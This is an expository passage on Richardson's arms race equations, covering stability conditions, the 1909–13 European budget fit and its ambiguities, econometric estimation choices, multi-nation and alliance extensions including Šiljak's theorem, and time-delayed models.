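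Olinick gives a faster example of the same case, x′ = 11y − 9x − 15 and y′ = 12x − 8y − 60. The balance point is x = 13, y = 12, and the growth rates are 3 and −20. In his solution, the decaying pattern adds to one side exactly what it takes from the other, so the dividing line is x + y = 25 and the long-run outcome depends only on the total. If the time unit is again a year, the growing pattern doubles in less than three months.

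In an encyclopedia article that appears alongside Ashford's, Anatol Rapoport found Richardson's fit to the pre-1914 figures much less interesting than the theoretical result that defence and fatigue determine whether a system is stable. He describes the hopeful branch of the unstable case as going past total disarmament to ever-increasing cooperation. This relies on Richardson's redefinition of negative arms levels as cooperation. Without it, both sides stay at zero arms.

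*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* emphasises the other branch, in which two nations without aggressive intent still race, but omits the condition that they must start above the dividing line. An observer who saw both nations arming would probably infer that at least one was hostile, and each government might infer it of the other. The lecture notes connect this with Richardson's suspicion that people mistake defensiveness (a large k or l) for aggression (a large g or h). The equations show that this mistake is possible, but not how often people make it, and Richardson offered the remark as a personal opinion.

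The grievances may also have opposite signs. With k = 0.3, g = 10 and h = −5, the balance point is at 25 and 0. The second side's goodwill exactly cancels its reaction to the first side's 25 units, so it stays disarmed even though its neighbour is armed and has a grievance.

### What each coefficient does

The next table starts from the stable example and changes one coefficient at a time. The last column shows how long the slower of the two patterns takes to halve.

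| Change | x₀ | y₀ | Slower growth rate (per year) | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 28.6 | −0.200 | 3.5 |
| k from 0.3 to 0.4 | 58.3 | 33.3 | −0.163 | 4.3 |
| l from 0.2 to 0.3 | 59.1 | 45.5 | −0.146 | 4.8 |
| a from 0.4 to 0.5 | 34.2 | 23.7 | −0.255 | 2.7 |
| b from 0.5 to 0.6 | 41.7 | 22.2 | −0.235 | 2.9 |
| g from 10 to 20 | 82.1 | 42.9 | −0.200 | 3.5 |
| h from 5 to 10 | 57.1 | 42.9 | −0.200 | 3.5 |

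Stronger defence reactions raise both sides' arms levels and slow recovery from a disturbance. As k rises, the equilibrium moves further out, until it disappears at k = 1.0. More fatigue on either side lowers both levels and speeds up recovery. Doubling either side's grievance raises both levels but does not change the halving time. Doubling the second side's grievance, for example, adds nearly 11 units to the first side's level.

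Either side can stabilise a runaway race by changing its own behaviour. With k = 1.2, the second side could do it by halving its defence coefficient, l, to 0.1. The race would then settle at 137.5 and 37.5 units, even with the first side as fearful as before. Reducing l only to 0.16 would also stabilise the race, but at a much higher equilibrium of 1,375 and 450 units.

Grievances never affect whether a system is stable, but in an unstable system they can determine whether the two sides race or disarm, because they move the line dividing those outcomes. With k = 1.2, g = −10 and h = −5, two sides with 200 units each are above the line and race. If goodwill were 50% stronger, with g = −15 and h = −7.5, the point on the line where both sides have equal arms would rise from 154 units each to 232, and the same two sides would disarm.

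### Disarmament without satisfaction

In a stable race, the equilibrium does not depend on the starting point, so a treaty that removes weapons and changes nothing else has no lasting effect. If the two sides in the stable example scrapped everything, they would rearm to 30 and 18 units after five years and 40 and 25 after ten, and would continue towards the old levels of 46.4 and 28.6.

Suppose that only the second side disarms, starting from that equilibrium. It begins to rearm at 14 units a year, 5 from its grievance and 9 from fear of the arms its rival still has. The first side's arms fall from 46.4 to 39 units over two and a half years, then rise again as the second side rearms.

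Richardson called the state in which x, y, g and h are all zero "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction", according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. This peace is permanent only if ab > kl. With k = 1.2, a single unit bought by mistake would start a runaway race, although a very slow one. If both sides have some goodwill, small purchases leave them below the dividing line, so zero arms is safe even with k = 1.2.

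Arms cuts can therefore matter more in an unstable system than in a stable one. With k = 1.2 and goodwill on both sides, a treaty that halved each side's arms from 200 units to 100 would take them across the dividing line, and they would then keep disarming without further treaties. With grievances on both sides, there is no dividing line at positive arms levels, so cuts only postpone the race.

### Three easy mistakes

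The sign of ab − kl has to be checked before interpreting an equilibrium, because the equilibrium's position does not by itself predict what the two sides will do. Smith notes that the reaction lines may cross at negative arms levels. Such an equilibrium is still meaningful, but it does not necessarily imply disarmament. Of the two negative equilibria in the table of four cases, one belongs to two sides that disarm and the other to two sides that arm without limit. The positive equilibrium in the unstable goodwill case is not a forecast either, since two nations would hardly ever stay there.

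If ab = kl, the formulas divide by zero. The reaction lines are then parallel and normally never meet. In the example this happens at k = 1.0, where the growth rates are 0 and −0.9. With grievances of 10 and 5, the two sides' arms end up growing by about 11.1 and 4.4 units a year, without limit but not exponentially. With no grievances the two lines coincide, and every point on them is an equilibrium. Beckmann and colleagues write that the lines are parallel whenever the two sides are identical. This is a mistake, because the lines of identical sides have slopes a/k and k/a on the same axes, which are equal only if k = a.

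An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near-tie is plausible. At k = 0.99 the race is stable, with an equilibrium at 4,975 and 2,000 units and a halving time of about 300 years. At k = 1.01 it grows without limit. No government could tell these two races apart within a lifetime.

The third mistake is to confuse instability with speed. If the grievances in the stable example were ten times as large, at 100 and 50, the first side would have 298 units after five years. In the runaway race with k = 1.2 and the original grievances, it would have 63, and that race would need more than 23 years to overtake the stable one. The speed of arming therefore does not show whether a race is stable. Early figures are also a poor guide when two races start from zero with the same grievances. After one year, the first side has 8.9 units in the stable race and 10.8 in the runaway race, while the second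 side has 4.7 and 4.8.

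## Fitting the equations to spending figures: Europe from 1909 to 1913

To apply the stability test to a real race, a modeller has to estimate the coefficients from figures. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, tried this on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reprints the defence budgets he used, in millions of pounds:

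| Year | France | Russia | *France and Russia* | Germany | Austria-Hungary | *Germany and Austria-Hungary* | **All four** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 115.3 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 119.4 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 127.8 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 145.0 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 166.7 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

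### Richardson's straight line

Five yearly totals are too few to estimate six coefficients, so Richardson simplified. He assumed that the two alliances were alike, with k = l and a = b. Adding the two equations then gives

x′ + y′ = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h.

Let S be the combined budget of the four nations. Richardson took x and y as budgets minus trade with the other side, and he assumed that this trade, U₀ + V₀ in total, was constant. The equation becomes

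S′ = (k − a)(S − C), where C = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a).

If the model is right, a plot of the yearly increase in S against S should be a straight line. Its slope is k − a, the instability coefficient, and it crosses the horizontal axis at C, the level at which spending would stay constant.

Each pair of neighbouring years gives one point. Between 1909 and 1910 the total rose by 204.8 − 199.2 = 5.6, and the average of the two totals was 202. The last column shows the best-fitting straight line through the four points.

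| Years | Mid-year total | Actual increase | Increase on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The line has a slope of about 0.73 per year and crosses the axis near £195 million. According to Futility Closet, Richardson wrote that the "marvelously good fit" left him incredulous, but that he could find no simple mistake.

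The slope gave a positive k − a, so he inferred that the race was unstable. He interpreted the crossing point, £194 million, as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have covered. In 1909 they spent £199 million, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I", he wrote. He concluded that the powers had been at equilibrium in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly smaller build-up might have prevented the war.

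Spending exceeded £195 million by about £4 million in 1909 and by £10, £20, £44 and £94 million in the next four years, so the excess roughly doubled every year. The method requires only yearly budgets, so it works for any rivals that publish them, including AI companies.

### What the line leaves undetermined

Four points are very few, and they are not independent, because each of the three middle totals is used to calculate two of them. The regularity is still real, though its cause remains in doubt. A line fitted to the first three points alone would have forecast a total of about £290 million for 1913, and the actual total was £289 million.

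The slope of 0.73 gives only the difference between the defence coefficient, k, and the fatigue coefficient, a. It fits k = 0.93 with a = 0.2, but also k = 1.86 with a = 1.13, which would mean that each side reacts twice as strongly to its rival. Other evidence on k does not settle which values are right. Richardson estimated k at 0.3 for Germany in the 1930s and assumed that k was proportional to a side's size. If each alliance counts as three Germanys, then k = 0.9, and a = 0.2 gives a difference of 0.7, close to the slope. But measured by their spending in 1909, the two alliances were only 1.3 and 1.8 times as large as Germany. Their defence coefficients would then be about 0.4 and 0.55, and fatigue would have to be negative to fit the slope.

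The crossing point is just as ambiguous, since C combines trade with grievances. If trade was £195 million, the grievances would add up to zero. If it was £300 million, the same line would imply grievances of about £77 million per year per year, and the alliances would be hostile even without arms. So we cannot tell from the plot whether goodwill or grievance prevailed in 1909, and Richardson's remark about love depends on an assumption about trade.

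Treating each alliance as one actor also hides what individual countries did. Germany spent less in 1910 and 1911 than in 1909, while French and Russian spending rose by £12.5 million. In 1913 Germany's budget rose by £27.2 million, more than half of the increase behind the last and most influential data point. The fit also leaves out Britain, although it was competing with Germany at sea.

The two alliances were not alike either. If each has its own plot, the slope is about 0.46 for France and Russia and 1.20 for Germany and Austria-Hungary. The assumption of equal coefficients also has a consequence that can be checked. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

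x′ − y′ = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h.

The gap between the alliances should therefore settle towards a fixed level. If fatigue is not negative, k + a is at least 0.73, and each yearly change in the gap should be less than half the previous one. In fact, the gap widened by 2.6, 6.7 and 10.6 million and then narrowed by 6.9 million. The equation for the sum accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the yearly increases, while the equation for the gap accounts for about 6%. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, point out that researchers usually test the sum and ignore the difference.

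Fitting a separate equation for each alliance, instead of assuming the two were alike, does not support the theory either. The estimates are k = −0.76 and a = −0.92 for France and Russia, and l = −0.16 and b = −1.44 for Germany and Austria-Hungary. All four coefficients have the wrong sign. Taken literally, they mean that each alliance armed faster because of its own arms and more slowly because of its rival's. These estimates are not very reliable, because each equation uses four points to estimate three coefficients, and the two alliances' budgets rose so closely together (correlation 0.97) that the data can hardly separate their effects.

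Rattinger holds that the data Richardson used as confirmation disconfirm his two-nation model. Wagner and colleagues find that data for 1907 to 1914 agree with the model, but that a simpler model of "self-stimulation", in which each side's arming leads it to arm further, could also explain them.

### The same line without any reaction

It is easy to build a model of this kind. Suppose each alliance has a routine level of spending, £111 million for France and Russia and £84 million for Germany and Austria-Hungary. Anything above this pays for officers, shipyards and arms makers, who lobby for more, so that the excess grows at a rate of 0.73 per year. Then

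x′ = 0.73(x − 111)

y′ = 0.73(y − 84).

Neither equation has a term for the other side's arms. Adding the two equations gives S′ = 0.73(S − 195), which is Richardson's line, so no measurement of the total, however precise, could distinguish this model from his.

The alliances' separate budgets give some evidence for the model without reaction over Richardson's. If each alliance has its own growth rate and routine level, the model without reaction has four adjustable numbers, as many as Richardson's equations for two similar sides (k, a, g and h). The best version is roughly x′ = 0.46(x − 105) and y′ = 1.20(y − 84). Its typical error in the eight yearly increases is £1.4 million, compared with £3.2 million for Richardson's version.

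This does not prove that lobbies caused the race, because a side that reacts late, or to plans its rival has announced but not yet paid for, could also appear to arm independently of its rival. Smith calls the general difficulty an identification problem, because different models can produce the same observations, and adds that expectations complicate it further. Still, the 1909–13 figures are the classic evidence for Richardson's theory, and they show no clear sign of the reaction it assumes.

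### Choices behind later estimates

Later researchers had longer series and better statistics, but their results depend on choices that the theory does not settle.

The first is the measure of arms. Analysts most often use military spending, as the Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes in discussing India and Pakistan. Smith reports that researchers often convert it into logarithms or shares of national income. Each conversion changes the question. In logarithms, two budgets growing at a constant 10% a year follow straight lines, so the acceleration that Richardson looked for disappears. If a country's economy and military budget both double, its share stays constant, although its rival now faces twice the spending.

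If a constant error in the exchange rate makes the second side's budget look 20% too large, the estimate of k will be too small by a factor of 1.2 and that of l too large by the same factor. Their product does not change, so the stability condition ab > kl is unaffected. But the error can make two similar sides look different, or two different sides look similar. An exchange rate that fluctuates from year to year is worse, because it can make arms appear to rise or fall when they did not.

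Richardson's equations are continuous but budgets are yearly, so the modeller must also choose a time step. Richardson plotted each increase against the mid-year total. Plotting the same increases against the total at the start of each year gives a slope of 1.15, and using the total at the end gives 0.54. All three slopes describe the same growth, at a continuous rate of about 0.77 per year, but someone who compared them directly would think they described very different races.

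Most later studies predict this year's arms from last year's arms on both sides. Smith notes that a country's own arms last year are a very strong predictor, so the rival's arms add little to the prediction. Rattinger points out that if the influences left out of the equation persist from one year to the next, the estimates are biased even with unlimited data. In the simplest case he considers, a side's arms depend only on its own past. If half of last year's arms level carries over and the omitted influences have a year-to-year correlation of 0.5, the standard method gives a carry-over of 0.8 instead of 0.5. A modeller would conclude that the side has much less fatigue than it does. The bias is smaller when the equation includes outside variables.

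Economists usually include national income in the equations, since a richer country can afford more arms. If two neighbours' economies grow together, their arms budgets may also rise together, and leaving income out would make the neighbours seem to be reacting to each other. But every added variable uses up data, and the effects of variables that move together are hard to separate. Rattinger cites a study by the economist John Lambelet of the Middle East arms race up to 1965, which fitted the figures impressively although, for this reason, many of its coefficients were not statistically significant.

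*The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) is one of the surveys that find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases until 1997, but even there, *Revisiting Arms Race between India and Pakistan* (Amir-ud-Din, Sajjad and Aziz, 2020) describes the causal relationship between the two budgets as asymmetric.

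### A test on the Ethiopian-Eritrean war

Beckmann and colleagues avoided the shortage of yearly figures by using daily ones. They tested the equations on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lasted from May 1998 to May 2000, with data that also covered about three years before and after it. They chose this war because they thought outside powers did not play a decisive part.

Here x and y stand for aggressiveness instead of arms, an interpretation from Kenneth Boulding. The data came from GDELT, a large database of coded political events. Each action by one country towards the other has a score between −10 and 10 for its effect on relations. The daily sum of these scores measured escalation, and the running total since the start of the data measured aggressiveness.

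The team then used Granger causality tests, which check whether one series helps to predict another. Each country's escalation depended on the other's level before, during and after the war, as the defence terms require. But a country's own level did not help to predict its later escalation in any of the three periods, although the fatigue terms, −ax and −by, imply that it should. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the data were inconsistent with Richardson's approach.

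They also found that escalation during the war came in three sharp peaks, which matched Eritrea's attack on Badme and the air war that followed in 1998, Ethiopia's offensive of February 1999, and its final attack in May 2000. The rainy season affected the timing because it hampered motorised troops. The smooth curves of the two equations cannot reproduce such peaks.

The failure to find a fatigue effect is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because a test on daily data could easily miss so slow an effect amid the noise of a war. With a = 0.4 per year, fatigue would reduce a side's level by only about 0.1% a day and a little over 2% in three weeks. The running total is also a doubtful measure of aggressiveness, since it counts an insult from 1995 as much as one from last week. The positive result doesn't establish fear or retaliation either, because a single battle can produce scores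 for both sides.

Beckmann and colleagues concede that the scores may be a poor measure, though they think it more likely that the model does not fit. An earlier version of the study, *The Boulding-Richardson Model Revisited* (Beckmann, Gattke and Reimer, 2015), concluded more narrowly that the data revealed problems with the psychological interpretation. The later paper added simulations of an extended model with three parties and random coefficients. In a typical run of 100 trials, only 13% settled down, and the team judged the equations of limited use for modelling escalation. But real states' coefficients are not drawn at random, so this percentage does not estimate how often real conflicts settle. The team also accepts that its criticism need not apply to arms races, for which Richardson designed the equations.

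## Extending the equations to several nations and to alliances

When three or more nations arm against one another, each needs an equation of its own, because it may react differently to every rival. For the first of three nations,

x₁′ = g₁ − a₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂ + k₁₃x₃

where k₁₂ is its defence coefficient towards the second nation and k₁₃ its defence coefficient towards the third. The other two equations have the same form. With n nations, the equation for nation i is

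xᵢ′ = gᵢ − aᵢxᵢ + Σ kᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other nations j.

The reaction matrix is a square table of the coefficients. Row i has −aᵢ on the diagonal and nation i's defence coefficients towards the other nations elsewhere. The grievances are left out because, as with two nations, they do not affect stability.

With n nations, there are n patterns of departure from equilibrium, each with its own growth rate. The equilibrium is stable only if every growth rate has a negative real part. With three or more nations, some rates may be complex numbers even if all defence coefficients are positive, and the patterns with those rates oscillate. Suppose A reacts only to B, B only to C, and C only to A, with defence coefficients of 0.3 and fatigue coefficients of 0.5. The growth rates are −0.2 and −0.65 ± 0.26i. The oscillation has a period of 24 years, but its size halves about once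 a year, so nobody would notice it. As long as no defence coefficient is negative, the growth rate with the largest real part is itself real, so a runaway race eventually grows steadily rather than in ever larger swings.

The number of coefficients rises quickly as nations are added. A model of two nations has six, counting grievances, and a model of n nations has n² + n, which is 110 for ten.

### When every pair is stable but the group is not

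Suppose that n nations are alike, each with fatigue a and a defence coefficient k towards each of the others. If all of them are the same distance u above equilibrium, each reacts to n − 1 rivals, so

u′ = (n − 1)ku − au.

This shared pattern grows at the rate (n − 1)k − a. In all the other patterns, the nations' distances from equilibrium add up to zero. The rivals of a nation at distance u then have a combined distance of −u, which gives u′ = −ku − au and a growth rate of −(a + k). That is always negative, so the equilibrium is stable only if

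(n − 1)k < a.

With k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, any two of the nations alone would be stable, because their shared growth rate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With all three, the rate is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so their arms grow without limit and their distance from equilibrium doubles every seven years. If each nation has a grievance of 5 and starts without arms, two nations approach 25 units each, while three pass that level after four years and reach 86 units each after ten.

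This happens because each nation responds to its rivals' combined arms. When one rival adds a unit, a nation wants another 0.6 units (k/a). When two rivals each add a unit, it wants another 1.2, so each round of reactions is larger than the last. Each of the three relationships would still look stable if examined separately.

Beckmann and colleagues miss this in their three-party version, where they call a system of identical parties stable whenever fatigue exceeds the defence coefficient. Their example of a stable system has fatigue of 0.1 and defence coefficients of 0.05. These values make the shared growth rate zero, so a disturbance that moved all three parties the same way would never die out.

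The result assumes that nations fear a newcomer as much as their existing rivals. If each nation instead divides a fixed amount of fear among its rivals, adding a third nation need not destabilise the system. With k = 0.15 towards each of two rivals, the shared growth rate is −0.2, the same as for the original pair.

### Testing a larger matrix

Real nations are not identical, but a quick stability check works for any matrix without negative defence coefficients. The system is stable if every nation's fatigue coefficient is larger than the sum of its defence coefficients, and unstable if every nation's fatigue coefficient is smaller than that sum. Mixed results require calculating the growth rates, which any statistics program can do.

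Richardson had no such program, but he could calculate the determinant, which equals the product of all the growth rates. If ten growth rates are all negative, their product is positive because the minus signs cancel in pairs. Any complex rates also come in pairs whose product is positive. So if the determinant for ten nations is negative, at least one growth rate must be positive.

A determinant with the same sign as a stable system's does not guarantee stability, because two positive rates have a positive product, just as two negative rates do. The three-nation example has rates of 0.1, −0.8 and −0.8 and a determinant of +0.064. Two such groups that ignored each other would form a six-nation system with a determinant of about +0.004. A stable six-nation system would also have a positive determinant, but both of these groups are in a runaway race.

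For an odd number of nations the sign reverses, so a stable group of three has a negative determinant. Dresselhaus applies the two-nation test, a positive determinant and a negative trace, to three nations unchanged, but every three-nation system that passes it is unstable. The thesis also concludes that three nations can be stable when two of them alone would not be, which is impossible if the members of each pair react equally strongly to each other, as the thesis assumes.

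### Ten nations in 1935

Richardson applied the n-nation equations to Europe's great powers, Czechoslovakia, Poland, the United States, China and Japan as they stood in 1935. Ward (2020) recounts in *Back to the Future* that he set the coefficients by judgement in September 1938, rather than estimating them statistically. He had spent several years following press and radio reports of friendships and animosities between nations, especially in the *Glasgow Herald* and on British radio. He apologised to all concerned and described the exercise as "partaking not only of science but also of art".

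Richardson printed the coefficients multiplied by 30. Germany's coefficient towards Czechoslovakia is 36, or 1.2 per year, while Czechoslovakia's towards Germany is only 2, or 0.07 per year. Both countries have a fatigue coefficient of 1.0, and Britain's is 1.5. He entered zero where one nation disregarded another's arms.

Germany and Czechoslovakia alone would have been very stable, since ab is 1.0 and kl is only 0.08. But the determinant of the ten-nation matrix is −0.37, which means at least one of the ten growth rates is positive, so the system is unstable.

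Adding up each nation's row shows that the instability comes from Germany, Japan and Italy, whose defence coefficients total more than their fatigue. Germany's total 5.5 per year against fatigue of 1.0, Japan's 2.8 against 1.0, and Italy's 2.4 against 0.5. China's total equals its fatigue, and for the other six nations fatigue is larger. If all ten had had equal arms and no grievances, only the three future Axis powers would have been increasing their arms.

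This pattern reflects how Richardson, a well-informed reader in Scotland, saw the world in the month of the Munich crisis. He already knew how much Germany had armed since 1935, so the matrix was not a forecast. A modeller who attributed more of that arming to grievances would get lower defence coefficients and possibly a stable system.

Richardson could not easily calculate the paths of ten nations by hand. Some eighty years later, Ward did it on a computer in a weekend, starting from military spending figures in the 1935 magazine article that Richardson had used. Ward knew of nobody who had done so before. He plotted the results for France, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany, and the calculated spending of all four grew explosively.

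Ward thinks the model probably exaggerates this growth, because Richardson underestimated how much high spending restrains further increases in peacetime. This criticism could be taken further. Raising every fatigue coefficient by the same amount lowers every growth rate by that amount, so a large enough correction would end the runaway race altogether. The determinant can't be used to work out how large, since it gives only the product of the growth rates. It shows that Richardson's judgements imply instability, but not whether they were accurate enough to rely on.

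### Šiljak's theorem on alliances

Richardson assumed that when nations form an alliance, their defence coefficients towards each other sink to zero. Šiljak worked out what follows from this, using mathematics that economists had developed to study prices in connected markets. He begins with a condition for stability. It must be possible to give each nation j a positive weight dⱼ such that

dⱼaⱼ > Σ dᵢkᵢⱼ

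where the sum runs over all the other nations i. The left side is the nation's own fatigue, and the right side adds up the reactions that its arms provoke in everyone else. Mathematicians call such a matrix quasi-dominant diagonal. If the condition holds and there are no grievances, each nation's arms do more to reduce the weighted total than to increase it, so the total shrinks to zero. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, provided no defence coefficient is negative.

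For two nations, the condition requires d₁a > d₂l and d₂b > d₁k. Suitable weights exist only if ab > kl, which is the familiar two-nation stability test. In the three-nation example, adding the three inequalities would require 0.5 times the sum of the weights to exceed 0.6 times that sum, so no weights can satisfy all three.

An alliance lowers some of the coefficients on the right and leaves the left side unchanged. Any weights that satisfied the condition before still satisfy it, so an alliance cannot destabilise a stable race. The same argument applies to a nation that becomes neutral. Equilibrium arms also fall, or at least do not rise, for every nation, including those outside the alliance. This is because each equilibrium level is the sum of successive rounds of reactions, and lowering a coefficient cannot make any round larger. (This part of the theorem assumes that no nation has goodwill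 in place of grievance.)

An alliance may stop a runaway race. If all three nations have k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, and two of them stop reacting to each other, the highest growth rate falls from +0.1 to −0.08.

### How outsiders can undo the gain

Šiljak concedes that nations outside an alliance may react more strongly to its members, and that his theorem does not cover this. In a small example, nations A, B and C each have a = 0.5, g = 5 and defence coefficients of 0.2 towards the other two. This race is stable, with 50 units each at equilibrium. A and B then form an alliance and stop reacting to each other. The table shows how the result changes across three strengths of C's reaction.

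| Case | C's coefficient towards A and B | Highest growth rate (per year) | A and B, each | C | Total arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.2 | −0.10 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 150.0 |
| Alliance, C unchanged | 0.2 | −0.22 | 20.6 | 26.5 | 67.6 |
| Alliance, C alarmed | 0.4 | −0.10 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 150.0 |
| Alliance, C very alarmed | 0.7 | +0.03 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If C's reaction coefficient stays the same, total arms fall by more than half. If it doubles, the total returns to 150 and the race recovers from disturbances no faster than before. If it rises above 0.625, arms grow without limit, although the race was stable before the alliance.

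A doubled reaction from C is quite plausible. While A and B were enemies, C could assume that each kept about half of its arms to use against the other. Once they are allies, C may have to plan for all of their arms. If A and B also react more strongly to C, a 41% increase on both sides is enough to cancel the alliance's effect on the growth rate, and a 77% increase makes the race unstable.

Members might also react less to C because they can count on each other's help. Morrow treats arms and alliances as alternative ways to gain security, each with its own political drawback. Arms take resources from the rest of the economy, while an alliance requires a state to give up interests that conflict with its ally's. In the example, if A and B halved their coefficients towards C to 0.1, C's coefficients towards them would have to quadruple to 0.8 before the growth rate returned to −0.1. So the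 theorem does not settle whether alliances calm arms races, because that depends on how reactions between allies and outsiders change, and Richardson kept those reactions constant.

### Allies who compete, and allies who economise

The assumption about the allies themselves is doubtful too. Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, considers it unwarranted because some allies remain rivals and some even fight each other. This objection only partly affects Šiljak's proof, which requires the allies' coefficients to fall but not to reach zero. If A and B halved theirs to 0.1 and C did not change, A and B would settle at 29 units each and C at 33, which is a smaller improvement but still a large one. If the alliance did not reduce A and B's fear of each other at all, there would be no improvement.

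Adding the allies' arms together, as Richardson did for 1909–13, is exact if the allies ignore each other, have the same fatigue, and provoke the same reaction per unit in outsiders. If two allies also react to each other with a coefficient m, their combined arms behave as if the alliance's fatigue were a − m instead of a. An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that the alliance was bearing its costs easily, when its members were arming against each other.

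Other allies spend less when their partner spends more. Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) notes that NATO's smaller members spend a smaller share of their incomes on defence than its larger members do. This is what one would expect if the smaller members relied on American arms, though it does not prove that they cut spending in response to them. Beckmann and colleagues represent such free-riding with negative coefficients between allies, which Šiljak's theorem excludes.

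Free-riding restrains an alliance's total arms but can make the split between allies unstable. Suppose each of two similar allies has fatigue coefficient a and arms more slowly by m for each unit the other holds. The difference between their arms levels then changes at the rate m − a. If m is less than a, the difference dies away, but if m is greater, it grows until one ally carries the whole burden. Beckmann and colleagues give an example in which all fatigue coefficients are 0.05 and all reactions have a strength of 0.1. They describe the result as a spiral with three imaginary growth rates, but the rates are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.25, so the system is unstable and does not oscillate.

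### Peacekeepers and aid

Negative coefficients can also represent a third party whose involvement makes both opponents arm more slowly, such as a peacekeeping force. Beckmann and colleagues give an example with the same numbers, fatigue of 0.05 and reactions of 0.1. Without the peacekeeper, the opponents are in a runaway race with a growth rate of 0.05. With a peacekeeper that becomes more involved as they arm, all three levels rise and fall indefinitely, with a period of about 47 years if the coefficients are yearly. In a second example with stronger fatigue, the oscillations die away. Removing this peacekeeper would restart the race, whereas removing a nation can never destabilise the others if no coefficient is negative.

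An outsider may instead help one party to arm, the case Ferejohn (1976) took up in *On the effects of aid to nations in arms races*. The effect depends on the form of the aid. In the stable example with A, B and C at 50 units each and no alliance, a single gift of weapons to A has no lasting effect, because all three eventually return to 50. A permanent subsidy that adds one unit a year to A's arming works like extra grievance, raising A's equilibrium by 4.3 units and those of B and C by 2.9 each. The subsidy adds ten units in total but gives A a lead of only 1.4 over each rival.

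Aid that covers the cost of A's existing arms is more dangerous, because it lowers A's fatigue coefficient. If that coefficient falls from 0.5 to below about 0.27, the arms race escalates without limit, even though no nation has become more hostile or afraid.

### Estimating who reacts to whom

Most later research modelled only two sides. Smoker (1965), in *Trade, Defence and the Richardson Theory of Arms Races*, studied seven nations, and Ward names Philip Schrodt's 1981 monograph on preserving arms distributions in a multipolar world as an outstanding exception. One obstacle is the number of coefficients to estimate. With ten nations, each equation has eleven, so it would normally fit eleven yearly changes in spending perfectly even if the theory were false, and a real test needs a longer series.

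Ward proposes replacing Richardson's newspaper reading with automated coding of the news. He counted the hostile physical acts, such as coercion and assaults, that each of 13 countries directed at each of the others in 2017, using ICEWS, a database built from more than 45 million news stories. The counts form a network in which stronger links stand for larger defence coefficients. Ward acknowledges that the network still lacks fatigue coefficients and a suitable scale. He suggests estimating the missing values with statistical methods for networks, or running the model repeatedly and adjusting it until its results match actual military spending.

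Counting hostile acts would make the judgements easier to repeat, but it does not measure how a country responds to another's arms. Two states may arm intensely against each other for years without any physical clash. The 2017 network also shows Israel directing a good deal of conflict at Germany, though the two are hardly arming against each other. The link between such counts and defence coefficients therefore needs testing before anyone uses the counts to judge stability.

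Ward's networks also change from year to year, whereas Richardson's matrix is constant. Other models let the relationships between states evolve. *Richardson and the Study of Dynamic Conflict Processes* (Kadera, Crescenzi and Zinnes, 2020) describes one by Lee, Muncaster and Zinnes that shows which combinations of friendship and enmity among three states persist and which turn into others. In Richardson's equations, the modeller has to decide when an alliance forms or breaks and change the matrix to match.

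## Adding delays and yearly decisions

The equations so far assume that each side reacts to current arms levels. Real governments react late, because they have to find out what the rival has, agree on a budget and build the weapons.

The Pentagon begins work on a budget about two years before Congress approves the money, according to the news site Breaking Defense. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's auditors, reports that the average time for a major American weapon programme to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. That figure is for developing new weapons, and buying more of an existing type is usually quicker. If x is yearly spending, the model can leave out most of the construction time, but if x is a stock of weapons, it must include all of it.

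The length of the delay matters less than which terms it affects. When intelligence is slow, a government has outdated information only about its rival's arms, since it knows what it owns. Slow budgets and factories delay every change, including cuts that a side makes because of its own costs. A modeller can represent the first case by delaying only the defence term, ky, and the second by delaying both ky and the fatigue term, −ax. The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether slow responses are dangerous.

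### When both arms levels are out of date

Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, delayed both terms by the same time τ:

x′(t) = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

y′(t) = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

Here y(t − τ) is the rival's arms level τ years ago. The delay does not change the equilibrium, because arms levels there are constant.

The two patterns of departure from equilibrium also keep the same proportions. If a pattern z used to shrink at the rate r, so that z′ = −rz, it now follows

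z′(t) = −rz(t − τ).

In the shared example, r is 0.2 per year for the shared pattern and 0.7 for the lopsided one. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2019), in *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review*, analyse this equation with r = 1 as the simplest system with a delay. On the borderline between dying away and growing, z swings with constant size, so it can be written as e^(iωt), where ω is the speed of the swing in radians per year. Substituting this gives

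iω = −re^(−iωτ) = −r cos ωτ + ir sin ωτ.

The real part requires cos ωτ = 0, and the imaginary part requires ω = r sin ωτ. As the delay lengthens from zero, both first hold at ωτ = π/2, where ω = r. The critical delay is therefore

τ = π/(2r).

A full swing then takes 2π/r years, so the critical delay is a quarter of a swing. When a side has just eliminated its excess arms, it is still cutting at the full rate, so it ends up with a shortage as large as the original excess.

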